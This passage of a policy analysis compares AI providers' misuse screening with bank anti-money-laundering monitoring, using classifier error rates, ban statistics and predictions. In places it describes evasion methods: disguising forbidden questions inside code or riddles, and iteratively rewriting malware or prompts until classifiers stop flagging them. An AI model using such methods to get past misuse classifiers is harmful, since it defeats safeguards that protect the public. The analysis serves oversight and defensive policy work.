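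| Cost of faking the signs | Mixed: new wording is cheap, but heavy disguise spoils the answers | Better if the seller tests running machines, no better if it reads paperwork | Better for the amount of computing, no better for identity |
| Speed of response | Better: software can stop an answer midway | Worse: nobody can recall a shipped chip | Better: the vendor can cut off access at any time |
| Feedback on missed cases | Slightly better: paid attackers and stored text | Better in principle: inspectors can count chips | No better |
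| Incentives | Mixed: pressure to over-block and to under-block | Worse: a refusal can cost millions | Worse: few legal duties and some very large customers |
| Going elsewhere | Worse for hacking, better for tasks that only the best models can do | Better: few companies make the chips, though many resell them | Worse: other vendors and other countries |

### Where AI companies differ from banks

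The rarity of offenders causes the least trouble for chip sellers. Suppose a server maker has 500 large buyers, ten of them diverters, and uses a red flag that fits half of diverters and 5% of honest buyers. It would flag five diverters and about 25 honest buyers, so 17% of its alerts would be true. If the payment firm used the same flag on its million customers, 100 of them offenders, only 0.1% of its alerts would be true. The server maker's buyers also spend enough that it can afford to visit all 30 it flags.

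Cloud vendors are in a similar position with their largest customers. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less computing than a training threshold or far more, so a customer just below it should stand out. They suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold.

Model providers' main advantage is that they can write down much of what they forbid. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) points out that anti-money-laundering work often has no stable definition of suspicious behavior in advance, and that the line between normal and suspicious moves as models and data change. By contrast, Anthropic has published a list of hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware, that Fable 5's classifiers should always block.

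The same list includes penetration testing, which Anthropic blocks on Fable 5 for now because the text of a request doesn't show who is doing the work or with what authorization. For these tasks, a provider has little more information than a bank does.

Disguising a request can greatly reduce the model's ability to help an offender. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across a block of computer code, or had the model answer in riddles and code names. On a test of PhD-level science, two disguises of this kind lowered an older Claude model's score from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively. Because the loss varies with the disguise, attackers can search for one that weakens the model less.

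An AI provider can block an answer in moments, but stopping the person misusing the system takes longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, criminals stole an AI access key during their break-ins and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. That is quick compared with the 30 days a bank has to report suspicious activity, but the same loose network once went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

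Providers also face pressure both to allow use and to restrict it. A wrongly blocked customer may leave, and for most kinds of misuse no American law requires a provider to look for offenders. But in June 2026 the US government responded to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities by imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

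It then found in tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still tightened the classifier. Banks in Takáts's model respond similarly to heavy fines.

Chip sellers feel less of this pressure because refusing a doubtful buyer immediately loses them a sale, and they may never learn where the goods went if they accept.

### One day of alerts at a model provider

An example shows how much work the low base rate would create if people had to review every alert. It combines two published figures from different companies with several assumptions:

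- **Volume (published).** ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026) gives this as still the latest official figure.
- **False positive rate (published).** Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% on Claude traffic, for classifiers that cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
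- **Transfer (assumption).** ChatGPT messages would set off these classifiers as often as Claude queries do.
- **Detection rate (assumption).** The classifiers flag 90% of forbidden requests.
- **Base rate (assumption).** One message in 10,000, in 1 million or in 100 million is forbidden. Nobody has published the real figure.
- **Review time (assumption).** A person spends five minutes on each alert for seven hours a day, and so clears 84.

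| Base rate | Forbidden requests a day | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 225,000 | 1.25 million | 15% | 17,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 2,250 | 1.25 million | 0.18% | 14,900 |
| 1 in 100 million | 25 | 23 | 1.25 million | 0.002% | 14,900 |

Innocent requests produce most of the alerts in every row, so the company needs nearly as many reviewers for 25 forbidden requests as for 250,000. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal 2024, or 12,870 a day, according to *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026). The company would have about 97 false alerts for each of those reports. Five minutes per alert is probably too low, since the 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people and reviewed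 only about 44,000 alerts a day.

Providers avoid most of this work by letting software refuse requests on its own. People are needed for decisions that do more harm when wrong, such as banning a customer or calling the police.

A second stage could shorten the queue. Suppose it examines different evidence, such as the account's history and the customer's verified employer. Assume it passes on 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the classifiers'.

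| Base rate | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are true | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 202,500 | 12,500 | 94% | 2,560 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,025 | 12,500 | 14% | 173 |
| 1 in 100 million | 20 | 12,500 | 0.16% | 149 |

The two stages together catch 81% of forbidden requests instead of 90%, but a provider in the middle row could check every remaining alert with 173 people on duty, and one alert in seven would be real. In the bottom row, reviewers would still see more than 600 alerts for each real one.

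Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The 0.05% already reflects screening by both a probe and a classifier, so another model that reads the same text will tend to repeat their mistakes. If the added stage passed on 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, the middle row would have 250,000 false alerts a day and need 3,000 reviewers, and 0.8% of the alerts would be true.

The 90% detection rate may also make repeat offenders seem easier to catch than they are. A jailbreak that works once often works again, so someone with a good one may get ten forbidden requests answered. If each request had an independent 90% chance of being caught, that person would almost certainly be noticed.

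### The pessimistic case

AI screening may share the main weaknesses of bank monitoring: offenders are rare, they can read the rules, the company seldom learns whom it missed, and anyone it refuses can go elsewhere. Rarity matters less than it does at a bank as long as software can act alone. The other three weaknesses need more testing.

Offenders can learn more about monitoring from model providers than from banks. Anthropic's list of blocked hacking tasks is public, and after a backlash over its hidden safeguards, the company agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their*). Banks, by contrast, must keep their suspicious activity reports secret.

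A case in Anthropic's threat report shows how an offender could use such a signal. A group that the company links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. An offender could use the same method to find prompts that get past a misuse classifier. But the group could test its malware without its victims knowing, whereas every test of a provider's classifier leaves a record with the provider.

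Feedback is also poor, though a little better than at banks because banned users can appeal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, a reversal rate of about 4% of appeals.

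The 42,000 reversals are probably a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, since some innocent people don't appeal. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because an innocent person has more reason to appeal. Neither number measures how many offenders Anthropic never banned.

The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, almost eight times as many as in the first half. More misuse, better detection or software that opens fake accounts in bulk could each explain the increase. The total includes bans for violations such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

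Whether an offender blocked by one model can get the same help from another depends on what they want. Fable 5 had demonstrated how to exploit only one vulnerability, and when Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, all eight other models it tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Blocking Fable 5 therefore kept nothing from an attacker in that case. For biological weapons, where Anthropic thinks Fable 5's help is unique, a refusal matters until another model can give the same help.

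Anthropic's threat report found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models except one case of illicit distillation. Effective safeguards could explain this, but so could other factors. Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the reporting period, and criminals who could do their work with older models had little reason to try to get past the stricter classifiers. Anthropic may also have missed some cases.

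### The optimistic case

An optimist can answer that model providers, unlike banks, can read the content, act at once, keep complete logs and review everything cheaply by machine.

The content does contain better signs than an offender's general profile. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored how concerning each account's use of AI was from 0 to 100, then checked which facts went with high scores.

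Signs that analysts usually rely on predicted the score poorly. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of attack techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each would account for less than a tenth of the variation. Whether someone used the chat window, the coding tool or the API made no measurable difference. The best sign was a request for help moving from one hacked computer to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that made this request scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

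The result favors specific behavior over profile, as the tests on bank data did, but it has the same flaw, because the scores are Anthropic's own judgments and rest partly on the same activity. The study also covered only accounts that had been caught, so the comparison can't show which signs separate hackers from innocent users. Even the best sign appeared in only 6.5% of the accounts.

Content is most useful for detecting misuse when someone has already catalogued it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against a list of known abuse material. A classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018. These figures don't measure how much new material the classifier missed.

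The claim about logs is weaker. A provider has a fuller record than a bank, but Anthropic's 30-day limit means it covers only a short period, and an offender can spread the work over several providers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns business customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now close together. Customers who dislike this have a reason to choose a provider that keeps less data.

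The evidence best supports cheap automated review. Anthropic estimates that its two-stage classifiers add about 1% to computing. Assuming a language model could review an alert for one cent, reviewing the 1.25 million false alerts in the example would cost $12,500 a day, compared with nearly $3 million a day for 14,900 human reviewers at $200 each.

Machines are harder to trust with decisions that reach beyond the conversation. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic voluntarily reported a user to the police without a published threshold for doing so. The law sets a threshold, however vague, for when a bank must report, but an AI company can decide for itself about most misuse, and a user can't know in advance what would lead to a report.

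### Lessons that others have taken from finance

Several authors have proposed bank-style rules for AI, but they disagree about how well those rules work in banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls customer checks for AI computing "a natural extension" of their "success in finance." It would require cloud companies to log usage under verified identities, report suspicious activity and deny large amounts of computing to unverified users. The shell company experiments cast doubt on that success, except in several countries that licensed and inspected their firms. The proposal's results would therefore depend on how well cloud companies were inspected.

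Egan and Heim read the history more cautiously. For more than a decade, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports increased sharply and customers became more evasive. They conclude that regulators should be willing to impose real penalties for deliberate violations while coaching companies that are trying to comply.

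They propose government spot checks and information sharing among vendors to counter customers who split their work among vendors or hide behind shell companies. Antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing customer information, so they suggest a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two vendors have in common. But in the simulations by Ni and colleagues, mandatory sharing barely helped until banks were paid for accuracy. A vendor that could lose a large customer by reporting it would have the same reason as the banks to hold back.

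*Regulating tech companies like banks* (Wheeler, 2026) proposes monitoring the use of AI instead of its training. Wheeler argues that nobody knows how to write a rule for safe training, but that it is easy to write one requiring companies to monitor for certain behavior, ban the accounts involved and report them. Examiners would test each company's monitoring, and fines would depend on whether the program worked, not on whether one offender got through. As an example, Wheeler cites the $1.3 billion penalty FinCEN imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for a badly designed, understaffed program.

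Fining companies for weak monitoring programs instead of single misses is probably the best idea to borrow, for the reasons Takáts's and Fearon's models suggest. Wheeler concedes that banks file defensive reports "no one reads." But Wheeler dismisses open models too quickly on the ground that most powerful ones need a host. That host would often be a cloud vendor, which normally can't see what its customers do, and British officials already link cheap open models to the rise in attacks.

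Egan and Heim agree with Wheeler that companies should verify large customers, keep monitoring them and report to a government body that can punish neglect. They differ over what to monitor because Egan and Heim worry about people who train a dangerous model, while Wheeler worries about people who use an existing one for crimes such as fraud.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for the most advanced AI, based on how regulators supervise the stability of the whole financial system. The poor results of red flags are weak evidence against such a scheme because it doesn't depend on picking out individual customers.

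Anyone who copies the banks' rules also has to choose a version. An AI law modeled on the older version would adopt the "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" that FinCEN is trying to end. The Treasury secretary has criticized that focus, according to Jenner & Block's *A Practitioner's Guide to FinCEN's New AML/CFT Rules*.

### Predictions that could prove wrong

The evidence supports some predictions specific enough to fail.

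| Prediction | What would count against it | Who would have to publish the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers will mostly catch careless, high-volume offenders and known methods. They will mostly miss people who use stolen or resold accounts or need only one answer. | Safeguards had already flagged most of the accounts that outsiders report | Model providers |
| Stricter blocking of hacking requests will move attackers to open models and resellers more than it reduces attacks. | AI-assisted attacks fall after a provider tightens its rules, with no rise on other routes | National cybersecurity agencies |
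| The November 2026 license rule for five countries will send diverted chips through other countries or American front companies within a year. | Random inspections elsewhere find nearly all the servers in place and running | The US Commerce Department |
| Identity checks on the largest cloud customers will expose some hidden training of powerful models, but very little hacking or fraud. | The checks lead to many hacking or fraud cases | Cloud vendors |
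| A law that heavily punishes single misses will bring many more reports, and a smaller share of them will be useful. | The share of reports that investigators use stays the same or rises | The agency that receives the reports |

The chip prediction is the least certain, because AI servers are easier to trace than most of the weapons parts rerouted to Russia, and governments may inspect more of them.

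Model providers could test the first prediction with information they probably already have. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists how the company learns of misuse: its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. For each case that began with an outside source, Anthropic could check whether its safeguards had already flagged the account. The share already flagged would approximate the safeguards' detection rate for offenders whom others noticed. Banks could run a similar check with the names that FinCEN sends them.

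Error rates would be easier to interpret if companies also published how many requests go to a second stage or a person. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that screens for malicious instructions hidden in text an AI reads. In a single test, one configuration had a false positive rate of 11.7% and a detection rate of 95% when the researchers counted its decisions one way, and rates of 1.5% and 0.8% when they counted them another way. It sent 68.5% of the traffic to a reviewer, which neither pair of rates shows. The paper recommends publishing that share along with the proportion of refusals that were correct.

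The base rate is the hardest number to get, but a provider could estimate it more easily than a bank could. If one exchange in a million is forbidden, a random sample of 3 million has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A language model could read the whole sample, and with a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would raise about 1,500 false alerts, which 18 people could check in a day at the pace assumed above. This model would have to be different from the one that screens live traffic, or it would probably miss the same requests.
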